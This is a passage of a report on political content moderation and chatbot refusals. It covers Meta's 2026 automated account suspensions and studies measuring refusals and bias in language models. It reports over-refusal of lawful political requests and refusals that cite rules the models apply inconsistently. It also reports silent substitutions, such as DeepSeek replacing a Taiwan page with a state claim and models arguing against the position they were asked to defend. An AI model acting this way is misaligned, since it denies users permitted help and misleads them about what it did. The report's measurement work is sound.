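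Ibrahim and Girmay's data exclude only very large effects on the two topics with enough accounts, Trump and Israel/Palestine, so their conclusion that the data rule out moderate-to-large suppression is too strong. They measure the gap with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random account from one side has more reach than a random account from the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Their best estimates are close to zero, at 0.08 for Trump and 0.06 for Israel/Palestine, but the confidence intervals run up to 0.49 and 0.51. A value of 0.5 would mean that accounts on the favoured side have more reach in three out of four such comparisons, which most people would call a large advantage.

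The audit also measures reach, not removals. A platform could wrongly delete more of one side's videos while giving both sides equal reach, and the accounts' typical view counts might not reveal it. The comparison of accounts also couldn't detect TikTok demoting a few individual posts, though a separate analysis of the videos found no reliable gap either.

### Meta's errors during the 2026 elections

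In October 2026 a protest movement, a candidate for the US Senate and the president of Brazil all accused Meta of restricting their accounts. Meta blamed errors in its systems each time (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*).

No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, held a national day of action on 17 October to encourage early voting. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account for roughly 90 minutes, and the organisers could not get back in for several hours. Meta, which has apologised, first said that the account had been posting, sharing or commenting at an unusually high rate. A day later, it said instead that its security systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in rapid bursts. Torff (2026), in *Meta Attributes Suspected Bot Activity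 for No Kings Instagram Suspension*, quotes spokesman Andy Stone as saying that the requests "resembled automated bot traffic". Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) also reports that "reading" activity was the trigger.

Ten days later, Instagram suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an account Florida Democrat Angie Nixon had created to reach Latino voters. The suspension came a week before the election, while her campaign was posting from a rally. According to Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*, the notice cited Meta's standards on "account integrity" and gave Nixon until April 2027 to appeal. The account was back by the next morning.

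A larger dispute arose in Brazil, where President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on 25 October. Lula's campaign accused Meta of favouring Bolsonaro through biased algorithms and AI restrictions. Wallace reports that the campaign cited restrictions on sharing some of Lula's posts and an error by Meta's automatic translator, which had turned "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") into "Flávio future president!!" The newspaper *Folha de S. Paulo* reported internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had been more restricted than Bolsonaro's. Bolsonaro's campaign later joined the case and said Meta had treated it unfairly too.

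On 15 October Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the two candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais a day. *Brazil Court Backs Equal Treatment by Meta* (Morales, 2026) reports that a majority of the judges backed the order the next day. The court then gave Meta 24 hours to show that it was complying and threatened to double the daily fine, according to *Meta races the clock to prove to Brazil’s electoral court* (MercoPress, 2026). Meta promised a human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising accounts, according to *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026). These reviews would help the candidates but not supporters who lost their own accounts.

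Lula won the election. On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, about $1.3 million, for complying late and incompletely with its orders and for making some data hard to verify. Hughes (2026), in *Brazil fines Facebook $1.3 million for failing to comply with court orders*, reports that the judges said there was no evidence so far that Meta had tried to influence the result, and that such a finding would require compelling evidence of intent. Lourenço (2026), in *Meta Fined for Defying Brazilian Court Orders During Election Season*, reports that the federal police opened an investigation the same day into suspected foreign interference, which will also examine whether anyone manipulated platform algorithms to help or hurt candidates.

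### Why these cases do not implicate a definition

None of Meta's explanations involves a harm category such as violence or hate. The No Kings suspension came from a bot-detection system that apparently reacted to how fast a tool was reading pages. Nixon's notice concerned the account, not the content of a post. In Brazil, Meta blamed global technical faults, anti-fraud measures and legal compliance. Correio do Brasil's *Meta diz ao TSE adotar regras iguais para Lula e Flávio* (2026) reports that Meta also cited a "technical limit" on how Instagram recommends collaborative posts. If these accounts are accurate, a narrower definition of violence or hate would not have prevented any of these errors.

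The explanations may be inaccurate or incomplete, since they come from the accused company, and the one for No Kings changed overnight. Brazil's electoral prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which they thought undermined the claim of technical faults. The anti-fraud measures could also include a definition broad enough to catch ordinary campaigning. Without seeing the rule, the flagged material and the system's records, outsiders can't tell whether a broad definition was to blame.

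The pattern is weak evidence of bias as well. All three complaints came from the left, but if each error were equally likely to affect the left or the right, all three would affect the same side a quarter of the time. Reporters are also more likely to hear about the suspension of a national movement than of a local club, and nobody has published the number of comparable errors that affected conservatives.

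Some of the Brazilian claims would be easy to test with matched pairs. "Presidiário" looks like "presidente", so the translator might make the same mistake about anyone. Putting Lula's name into the same sentence, and repeating this with many other insults, would show whether the translator treated the candidates differently.

### Fewer mistakes on average

The errors came while Meta was replacing human reviewers with language models. According to a *Financial Times* report that Wallace cites, the models handled about half of review requests by June 2026, and Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Meta as saying that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations.

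Like Meta's global precision figures, this average could hide worse results on politics. For example, human reviewers might make 1,000 mistakes, including 50 on political posts, while a model reviewing the same material makes 870, including 100 on political posts. The model would make 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on political posts.

Harrison Dupré summarises a much less favourable account that Meta employees gave anonymously to the *Guardian*. The employees described "skeleton teams" and systems that miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and said that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. A few insiders can't establish an error rate, and accuracy could have improved on average even if their complaints are true. To settle the matter, Meta would have to publish error rates for political posts by language and political side, and let outsiders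 check a sample of the removed posts. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues asked platforms to preserve removed posts because neither researchers nor critics could see what had been taken down.

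## When do chatbots refuse political requests?

Leading chatbots now refuse few political requests outright, but the refusal rate varies with the model, the task and the country concerned. It is often hard to tell why a chatbot refused. A separate filter may have placed the request or the answer in a harm category and blocked it. The model may have learned in training to decline such requests. Or the operator may have discouraged the model from answering them through the system prompt, the written instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Narrowing the definition of a harm category would reduce refusals only if the filter, the training or the instructions relied on that definition.

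### Repeating Wikipedia

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, tested chatbots with Wikipedia pages, which hardly anyone would want to block. They matched 3,121 pages to 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 topics that Chinese censors often suppress. Their monitoring system, AI Watchman, adds the words "repeat after me:" before each page and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and to the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot. DeepSeek gets the pages in English and Chinese. The system also sends the text, without the added words, to OpenAI's moderation service. It repeats the queries every week or two to detect changes.

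In the summer of 2025 the refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%:

| System | Pages refused or flagged | Category with the most refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | US political figures, led by Joe Biden |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% | Topics sensitive in China |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% | Topics sensitive in China |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 2.4% | Topics sensitive in China |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | Politics and government |

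Refusals that give the text's length as a reason account for most of the difference between the two GPT models' refusal rates. They make up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without them, both rates would be a little over 1%. But length may not be the real reason. GPT-4.1 refused to repeat a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, with length as the stated reason, yet it repeated a longer page in more than 380 cases in the data.

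The written definition of violence explains many of the moderation service's flags. Violence was the stated reason for 81.5% of them, including those on an account of the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter and on an article about human rights violations in Turkmenistan. OpenAI's current definition of violence covers the account of the crash because it depicts death. Under the narrower 2022 definition, the same flag would have been a classifier error.

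A separate filter is the most likely explanation for many of DeepSeek's refusals. DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on topics sensitive in China, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Many of DeepSeek's refusals came as an error code with the words "Content Exists Risk", although the requests were correctly formed. DeepSeek treated only seven English pages and three Chinese ones differently between runs, compared with 173 for GPT-4.1. A fixed filter would behave this way, and Chinese law requires AI companies to make generated content reflect "core socialist values". But outsiders can't see which written categories, if any, the filter applies.

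GPT-5 also returned some error codes, with a message about limited access "for safety reasons", so a filter may account for some of its refusals. GPT-4.1 refused only in ordinary sentences, which makes training the more likely cause but doesn't prove it.

### Sudden changes on Israel and abortion

Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. Each topic has at most ten pages, so this was a rise of at most four pages, from two to six. GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no similar increase. In early September, GPT-5 began to refuse two abortion pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", after previously refusing none. Its replies mentioned "detailed medical instructions or dosages". About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for abortion pages reached 30%.

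OpenAI announced neither change. Dai and colleagues point out that the first came while negotiators were discussing a ceasefire in Gaza, and the second while Texas legislators were debating a bill to let private citizens sue people who supply abortion pills. The bill passed on 3 September. Israel and abortion are in the news so often that almost any change would have coincided with something, so the timing does not establish that OpenAI reacted to either event. OpenAI's moderation categories don't explain GPT-5's stated reason, because none of them covers medicine. An unannounced policy, a routine model update and chance are all possible causes.

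To check whether the refusals were due to chance, the researchers ran several pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused a control page, "Skilled worker". It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating the text in the other 12. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs.

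A model that refuses a page 75% of the time will still accept it in one run out of four, so comparing two single runs can mislead. Suppose a model refuses each of two pages half the time. There is a 1 in 16 chance that it repeats both in one run and refuses both in the next, which would make the refusal rate for a ten-page topic appear to jump from 0% to 20%. Across 52 categories and several models, some such jumps will happen by chance. The high refusal rates in the reruns make a real increase likely for GPT-4.1, as Dai and colleagues conclude. The evidence for GPT-5 is weaker because it consists of two pages.

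Repeated runs would solve this problem, but they are expensive. Dai and colleagues estimate that a year of weekly single runs would cost about $11,000 to $14,000, and that repeating them enough to measure random variation could multiply that cost by a hundred. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the models' growing influence on political debate justifies long-term monitoring despite the expense.

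### Flyers against kings and presidents

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary politics than asking a chatbot to repeat an encyclopedia. In March 2026, researchers asked ten models to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

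On average the models refused 14% of the requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models. The study gives separate figures for eight of them:

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
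| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

(The study calls the first model Claude Sonnet 4, but the identifier it lists belongs to version 4.5.)

The models often cited rules they applied inconsistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Saudi Arabia's crown prince. One refusal included the claim that it could not criticise him "or any other specific political leader", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused most requests about China's president on similar grounds but wrote every flyer against the presidents of Chile and Turkey. In one reply about the King of Thailand, it cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. A model's stated reason is also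 generated text, and the Oversight Board warns that it is not a reliable account of what caused the refusal.

National law doesn't fully explain when chatbots refuse political requests. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro wrote every requested flyer against him. Taiwan protects political criticism, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other four places with permissive speech laws. The model may have treated anything close to a dispute with China as sensitive, though the study can't confirm this.

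The researchers switched off the extra safety filters in Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and no refusal came back as a moderation error, so those filters can't explain the gap. Every model also received the same short system prompt telling it to follow the user's instructions exactly. Training is the most likely remaining cause. But the study can't show whether a model learned to avoid criticising the Thai king from a developer's written policy, from human ratings of its answers, or from the cautious tone of what people publish about him.

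The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job or deserved the user's support. The models refused 41% of those requests for both groups of countries. Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and the DeepSeek models almost never refused, while Gemini 3 Flash, which had written every flyer and limerick, was among those that refused most often. A developer who wants to avoid accusations of bias might train a model to withhold its own opinions while still helping users express theirs. The models also refused requests to justify or satirise violence at similar rates, 94% for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones.

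When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries than in permissive ones. Of 232 such answers, 57% mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12% of 145 answers about permissive countries. This suggests another explanation for the refusals to write flyers. The request stated that the protest was taking place in the country concerned, where a flyer could get someone arrested, so a model trained to protect people from danger might refuse for that reason rather than out of deference to the government. Researchers could test this by changing the request so that the protest against the Saudi crown prince takes place in Brisbane.

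The study has other limits. Its statistical model estimates that the odds of refusal are about 8.6 times higher for the restrictive places, but the estimate is imprecise because there were only ten places (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 27). All the requests were in English and came from one country. The researchers tested the underlying models, not the finished chatbots, so a product that leaves Microsoft's default filter on could refuse more.

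### What new instructions changed

The clearest evidence that written instructions can cause refusals comes from SpeechMap, a volunteer project that prompts models to write controversial speech. A second model labels each reply as complete, evasive or a denial. When SpeechMap first tested xAI's grok-4-fast, the version that reasons before answering completed 77.5% of the requests. xAI then changed the system prompt, the written instructions it gives the model, and asked for a new test. Completion rose to 94.1% in that version and from 77.9% to 97.9% in the version without reasoning, where the share of incomplete answers fell by about nine-tenths.

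The test compared the same named models before and after a known change, so it is much better evidence of cause than a comparison between companies, though it relies on xAI's account of what it changed. SpeechMap's report does not quote the old or new prompt, so readers can't tell from it whether the old one contained an overly broad category or only urged caution.

SpeechMap also ranks AI companies by the scores of all the models they released in the previous six months, giving the most weight to the most recent. In the latest ranking, online by May 2026, the French company Mistral had replaced xAI in first place. Google DeepMind was third and Anthropic 20th. xAI lost the lead because its Grok 4.20 model completed 98.2% of requests with reasoning but only 62.6% without it. SpeechMap suggests that the gap may come from training the model to reason, which can alter its other behaviour, but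 it has not tested this.

The labels behind SpeechMap's scores are less certain than the decimal places suggest. SpeechMap recently replaced OpenAI's GPT-4o with Grok-4.1-fast as its judge, mainly to save money, and about 5% of 569,000 labels changed. The overall completion rate barely moved, but Anthropic's index fell from 42.9 to 39.3. Grok's developer, xAI, is one of the ranked companies, so its model now grades its competitors' models, though the switch did not return xAI to first place.

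A high score isn't necessarily good, either, because some of the requests are for very offensive speech, which a newspaper might reasonably want its chatbot to refuse to write. The score also doesn't measure whether a model helps opposing sides equally, because it counts completed answers without comparing them.

### Opposite requests in American politics

Anthropic designed its 2025 evaluation for that comparison. It gives a model two requests that differ only in the side they take. One pair described in eWeek's *Anthropic* asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it. A grading model gives three scores:

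- **Even-handedness** measures whether the two answers show equal depth and engagement.
- **Opposing perspectives** measures whether the answers acknowledge counterarguments.
- **Refusals** measures whether the model declines to engage with the request.

Anthropic's open-source political-bias test has 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. Its refusal score identifies models that treat both sides alike only by refusing both.

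Fortune (2025) reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. This is the same Claude model that refused 59% of requests for the flyers and limericks about restrictive countries. The two results are compatible because a model can treat American Democrats and Republicans alike and still treat the American and Saudi governments differently. Anthropic's test covers only US politics and single exchanges, a limit the company acknowledges, according to a summary by Plushcap.

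The choice of grader affects the scores. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares Claude and GPT-5 as graders and finds that Claude seemed to put more weight on whether the two answers matched in substance and presentation. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes the company's admission that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

In its 2025 evaluation, OpenAI scored answers one at a time for five kinds of bias and reported that GPT-5 showed less bias than any of its earlier models. This method can detect a slanted answer even if the model would slant its answer to the other side just as much. But it does not directly compare how much the model helps each side, as Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*.

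Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's paired requests on newer models in 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. Grok 4 had scored 96%, but part of the drop may be due to a change of grader, since Phan and colleagues used GPT-5.5. Companies have since replaced most of these models, and the scores may not apply to their successors.

The researchers also built a harder test from 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. In one example, they asked GPT-5.5 for an attack on Christianity and one on Islam. It wrote 497 words against Christianity but declined to write a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a criticism of particular doctrines and movements instead. Either answer could seem reasonable on its own, and a reader would notice the difference only by comparing the two.

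One score in this test measures whether a model frames the two sides alike. GPT-5.5 got 38% and Grok 4.3 got 25%. On the other score, called helpfulness consistency, they got 76% and 72%. This score averages how helpful each answer is on its own, so it doesn't measure whether a model helps both sides equally. A model that was fully helpful to one side and half as helpful to the other would score 75%, the same as a model that was 75% helpful to both.

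Training can change these results substantially. Phan and colleagues trained a small Alibaba model on about 1,000 political prompts, rewarding it for balanced and useful answers, and its score on Anthropic's test rose from 82% to 98%. Written instructions were less effective. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the framing became more balanced, but the answers became less helpful by a similar amount. Anthropic uses both methods, so its published scores don't show how much each contributes. US agencies that buy models under the 2025 neutrality order can ask vendors for paired tests like these, but they couldn't determine from a high score alone which method had produced it.

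### Sixteen languages

Tests in English can miss differences that appear in other languages. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 subjects in 16 languages. For each subject and language, each model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A program trained to tell the first two groups apart then placed the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for). In an invented example, a model's neutral passages on immigration might average −0.1 in English and +0.3 in Thai.

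The average position of the neutral passages shifted with the language, and the shifts were similar across models. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. No language's passages leaned the same way on every subject.

The ratio covers only the systematic variation, which made up 12% of the total, so language accounts for about 7.5% of all variation. The other 88% came from differences between passages that the same model wrote on the same subject in the same language, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Rephrasing a question may therefore change the answer more than translating it.

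The study also found about 790 refusals among roughly 74,000 passages, or about 1%. Requests to argue against a position produced 2.86 times as many refusals as requests to argue for one, mostly in three of the 11 models. The "for" requests covered support for defence operations and national identity as well as environmental and gender policies, so "for" does not mean left-wing. In a separate grading of paired answers, 14.5% of the pairs were rated uneven, and gender, immigration and climate change had the worst results in all 11 models. Another judge rated only about 3% uneven, but the three judges agreed on which subjects were worst.

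The models come from nine companies, so a single company's harm category probably doesn't explain the shared pattern. Similar training texts are a more plausible explanation. But Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a language from the effect of the translations, because one model translated all the prompt phrases. They also did not test whether filters separate from the models caused the refusals.

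### Answers that replace a refusal

Refusal counts can fall without models becoming more willing to help. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models. Refusals had decreased since a similar exercise in 2024. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* concludes that outright refusal "has declined and become rare", although Alibaba's Qwen3 systematically refused. Grok 4 got a perfect score on the prompts. It also came first, and Qwen3 last, in the overall ranking, which included company policies and transparency.

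In SpeechMap's data, by contrast, denials make up 28% of all responses and evasive answers only 7%. Both findings may be right, because SpeechMap's total includes many old and small models and some deliberately extreme requests, while the think tank tested eight leading models of 2025.

The think tank also found a less obvious form of redirection, in which a model argues against the position it was asked to defend. In a test by its partners at Princeton University, some models asked for social media posts against a viewpoint wrote posts in favour of it 22% of the time. The Future of Free Speech describes this as "common", but its executive summary refers to "modest evidence" of such behaviour. The more cautious description seems safer, because the 22% applies only to some models and one kind of task.

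A filter that only blocks text could not have written those posts, so the model must have produced them because of its training or instructions, or because it misunderstood the request. The think tank argues that company design choices matter more than the training text, which probably differs little between companies. This is plausible, but companies disclose neither their training data nor the details of how they reward answers, so outsiders cannot trace the behaviour to a written category.

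Dai and colleagues found similar substitutions. GPT-5 declined to repeat a page on the "Weinstein effect", the wave of sexual misconduct allegations against prominent men, and offered a "neutral overview" instead. DeepSeek sometimes replaced the text of a page about Taiwan with a statement that the island is an "inalienable part of China", without telling the user about the change.

AI Watchman leaves such silent substitutions out of its refusal rate, but the Oversight Board counted a flyer without criticism as a refusal. If a model openly refused 2% of requests and silently substituted something else for another 10%, its refusal rate would be 2% by the first method and 12% by the second. This is one reason not to compare percentages from different studies directly.

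Chatbots also refuse some forms of political writing more often than others. Most models in the think tank's study were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post about the same issue. Most models in the Oversight Board's study refused more requests for flyers than for limericks. Training that discourages persuasion or political action could produce both results. A filter based only on topic would treat an abstract argument and a post about the same issue alike.

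### The website and the developer's route

The Oversight Board and the think tank used an API, which lets other software send requests to a model. Most people use a website or an app, where the company may add its own system prompt and filters. Dai and colleagues approximated ChatGPT by counting a page as refused if either the model or OpenAI's moderation service rejected it.

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, compared the two routes directly. In October 2025 they put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the website and the API. Some concerned politics or religion, and others were openly hateful. Two of the researchers, working together, and two AI models then judged which answer in each pair was more restricted:

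| Judge | Gemini, website stricter | Gemini, API stricter | ChatGPT, website stricter | ChatGPT, API stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

Lipphardt and colleagues' table supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that the websites are consistently more restrictive. By McNemar's test, the differences that the researchers and GPT-4o found could be due to chance. Only Claude found a clear difference, and it agreed with the researchers on just 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. Much of the disagreement was over answers that gave real information along with warnings, which some judges counted as restriction and others as helpful context.

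Answer length also differed between the website and the API. ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website, while Gemini's were shorter there. Different system prompts or length settings could cause this without any filter, and longer answers have more room for the warnings that Claude may have counted as restriction. The researchers could not see which of these applied, and neither Google nor OpenAI discloses whether its content rules differ between its website and API.

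## Do narrower definitions work, and what do they let through?

Narrower definitions can greatly reduce wrongful flags, but only if the model that applies them follows the wording. In tests, models often misread exemptions, and the settings that were more cautious about flagging text missed some harmful text.

### Rewriting a definition of violence

This invented definition borrows its subjects from Microsoft's evaluators: "Violence: content about weapons, shootings or killings, including gun makers and gun associations." Four invented texts can test it:

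- **News.** "Before the attack, the court heard, he had posted: 'Every judge in this county will die.'"
- **Advocacy.** "Join the NRA and help us fight the bill on Friday."
- **Medical question.** "How long can someone survive with an untreated gunshot wound in the thigh?"
- **Threat.** "Vote for the bill on Friday, senator, and you won't get home."

The definition covers the three harmless texts. It may miss the threat, which mentions no weapon and only implies a killing. Four changes turn it into a conduct-based definition:

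1. **Remove lawful organisations.** The definition becomes "content about weapons, shootings or killings". The NRA post now passes, and nothing else changes.
2. **Name the prohibited acts.** The definition becomes "content that threatens to injure or kill someone, openly or by implication, that urges or praises such violence, or that seeks or gives help in committing it". This clearly covers the threat to the senator. But the news report repeats a threat, and an answer to the medical question could help an attacker.
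3. **State the exemptions.** The definition now excludes news and history, arguments about laws or lawful organisations, questions and advice about injuries, and counter-speech that quotes violent language to criticise it. The news report and the medical question pass. Unfortunately, the threat is also an argument about a bill, so a moderator might exempt it as advocacy.
4. **Add borderline examples.** "Pass this tax, mayor, and we'll burn your house down" is prohibited. "Pass this tax, mayor, and we'll vote you out" is allowed. The pair shows that a political purpose does not excuse a threat.

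| Version | News | Advocacy | Medical question | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Flag | Flag | Flag | Unclear |
| Without organisations | Flag | Pass | Flag | Unclear |
| Prohibited acts named | Unclear | Pass | Unclear | Flag |
| With exemptions | Pass | Pass | Pass | Unclear |
| With examples | Pass | Pass | Pass | Flag |

These judgments come from reading the definitions, not from testing them in a filter. The final version covers less lawful speech than the original and covers the threat more clearly, but it is several times longer. Real policies run to thousands of words. Majumdar and colleagues counted 3,014 in Bluesky's and 26,298 in Meta's.

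Meta announced a similar change in March 2026. It said it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa "when combined with content-level threat signals", and no longer because of the subject alone.

### Longer policies and fewer flags

The best evidence that detailed wording helps comes from ModerationBench, the set of 4,000 labelled Bluesky posts that Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026. They gave 12 general-purpose models up to three layers of Bluesky's policy:

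- short definitions of each label (242 words)
- the principles behind the rules (1,574 words)
- detailed rules on what each label covers and excludes (1,198 words)

The detailed rules on threats, for example, do not count hyperbole, dark humour or fiction as threats. The rules on intolerance allow harsh criticism of ideas but not attacks on people for their identity.

On 1,000 random posts, adding the detailed rules reduced flagging in every model, roughly halving it. It also raised the models' F1 scores by up to 25%. F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

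F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model can't get a high F1 score just by flagging less, because its recall would fall. The principles were less useful, and two models flagged more random posts when given them. A company that wants fewer wrongful flags should therefore probably write specific rules before a general commitment to free expression. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of exemptions, though, because the layer that contains them also describes in detail what each label covers.

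A second test used 1,000 posts from news organisations, governments, charities and scientific and academic bodies, none of which the human annotators considered harmful. Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of them under its own categories and 4.5% under Bluesky's policy. Using Bluesky's policy also raised the share of Bluesky-moderated posts that it caught from 53% to 61%. Some of the flags under its own categories may have been correct by Meta's definitions, which cover subjects such as specialised medical advice. The general-purpose model from which Meta built Llama Guard 4 flagged only 2.0% under Bluesky's policy, so better wording did not fully make up for training on a fixed set of categories.

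Even with the full policy, the models missed a lot. The best of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had a recall of 67% on the random posts, so it missed a third of the harmful ones. Google's open model Gemma 4 shows the trade-off. The researchers tested it once with the full policy and once with the short definitions plus examples of posts that Bluesky had labelled. The published rates fit a sample with 24 harmful posts, which gives these approximate counts:

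| Gemma 4's guidance | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Full written policy | 8 | 22 |
| Short definitions and past decisions | 2 | 49 |

Which result is better depends on the site's priorities. A platform worried about missing threats might prefer the second, while a newspaper moderating its comments might prefer the first. The difference of six is also uncertain because there were so few harmful posts.

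Even with exemptions, classifying posts required judgment. When Gemma 4 labeled a post rude and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 labeled it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while Qwen tended to cite the exemptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements and agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases.

### Can models follow a policy they have just been given?

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two free models for operators who write their own definitions. The models take a developer's policy as input each time they classify a text. The larger one, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, fits on a single high-end chip. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI acknowledged that traditional classifiers trained on large data sets still do better on complex tasks.

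Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well models follow such policies. They used 1,000 invented conversations between users and chatbots, each with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first has about 16 separate rules. The second adds exceptions, which can excuse a violation, and conditions, which can create one, for a total of about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules and expresses them in made-up concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it already knows about safety. A model had to list every rule that the conversation broke, and no others:

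| Model | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With made-up concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

These scores understate accuracy on individual rules, because one mistake makes the whole list wrong. If mistakes were independent, a model with accuracy *q* on each of *n* rules would get the whole list right with probability *q*ⁿ. GPT-5.5's 54.0% then implies an accuracy of about 96% per rule, and so does its 35.3% on the longer policy, so its lower score there may be mainly due to the number of rules. The guard model's implied accuracy falls from about 94% to 87%, so exceptions and conditions do seem to have made it less accurate.

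The errors resemble those that block lawful speech. Models matched keywords without checking who was speaking, and GPT-5.5 sometimes attributed a claim to a chatbot that had only quoted or denied it. A filter that did this would flag the news report in the table above. Models also applied exceptions after seeing just one phrase that seemed to fit, which could let a threat pass as advocacy.

One practical solution is to ask the model about each rule separately and give it only the related rules. This raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's score on policies with exceptions and conditions from 2.0% to 42.3%, but it requires many more queries. An operator could ask whether a text contains a threat, then whether the writer makes the threat or merely reports it.

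The benchmark has weaknesses. Language models wrote the conversations, policies and labels, and human experts checked only a sample. The scores exclude refusals, which were 7.9% of cases for GPT-5.5. Newer models have come out since the test and may do better.

### Slurs that the policy does not prohibit

Linguists call a slur reclaimed when members of the group it targets use it with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested whether moderation systems recognise this, using 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs, against Black people, gay people or women. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and in about 59% of cases most of them considered the use reclaimed.

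The systems' agreement with these judgments ranged from slightly worse than chance to weak, with a Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. They generally did worst on the slur against Black people. The written policies explain only some of the failures:

- **Llama Guard 3** defines hate as content that "demeans or dehumanizes" people for their personal characteristics. Friendly use within a group does neither, but the model often flagged it as hate, so it departed from its definition.
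- **ShieldGemma**, from Google, has a policy that names racial slurs as prohibited but permits positive references to a group. Its wording is ambiguous, so the definition may share the blame.
- **WildGuard**, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every hostile one. Its documentation doesn't define its hate category, and its developers designed it to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

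The researchers then added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for hostile ones, so the exemption helped reclaimed speech more but also made the model more likely to miss abuse. Chance and Chang report that ShieldGemma's F1 for recognising reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain in the study. But a filter that passed every post would score 0.74 on the same data, because most of the posts are reclaimed uses. Much of the gain may come from flagging less.

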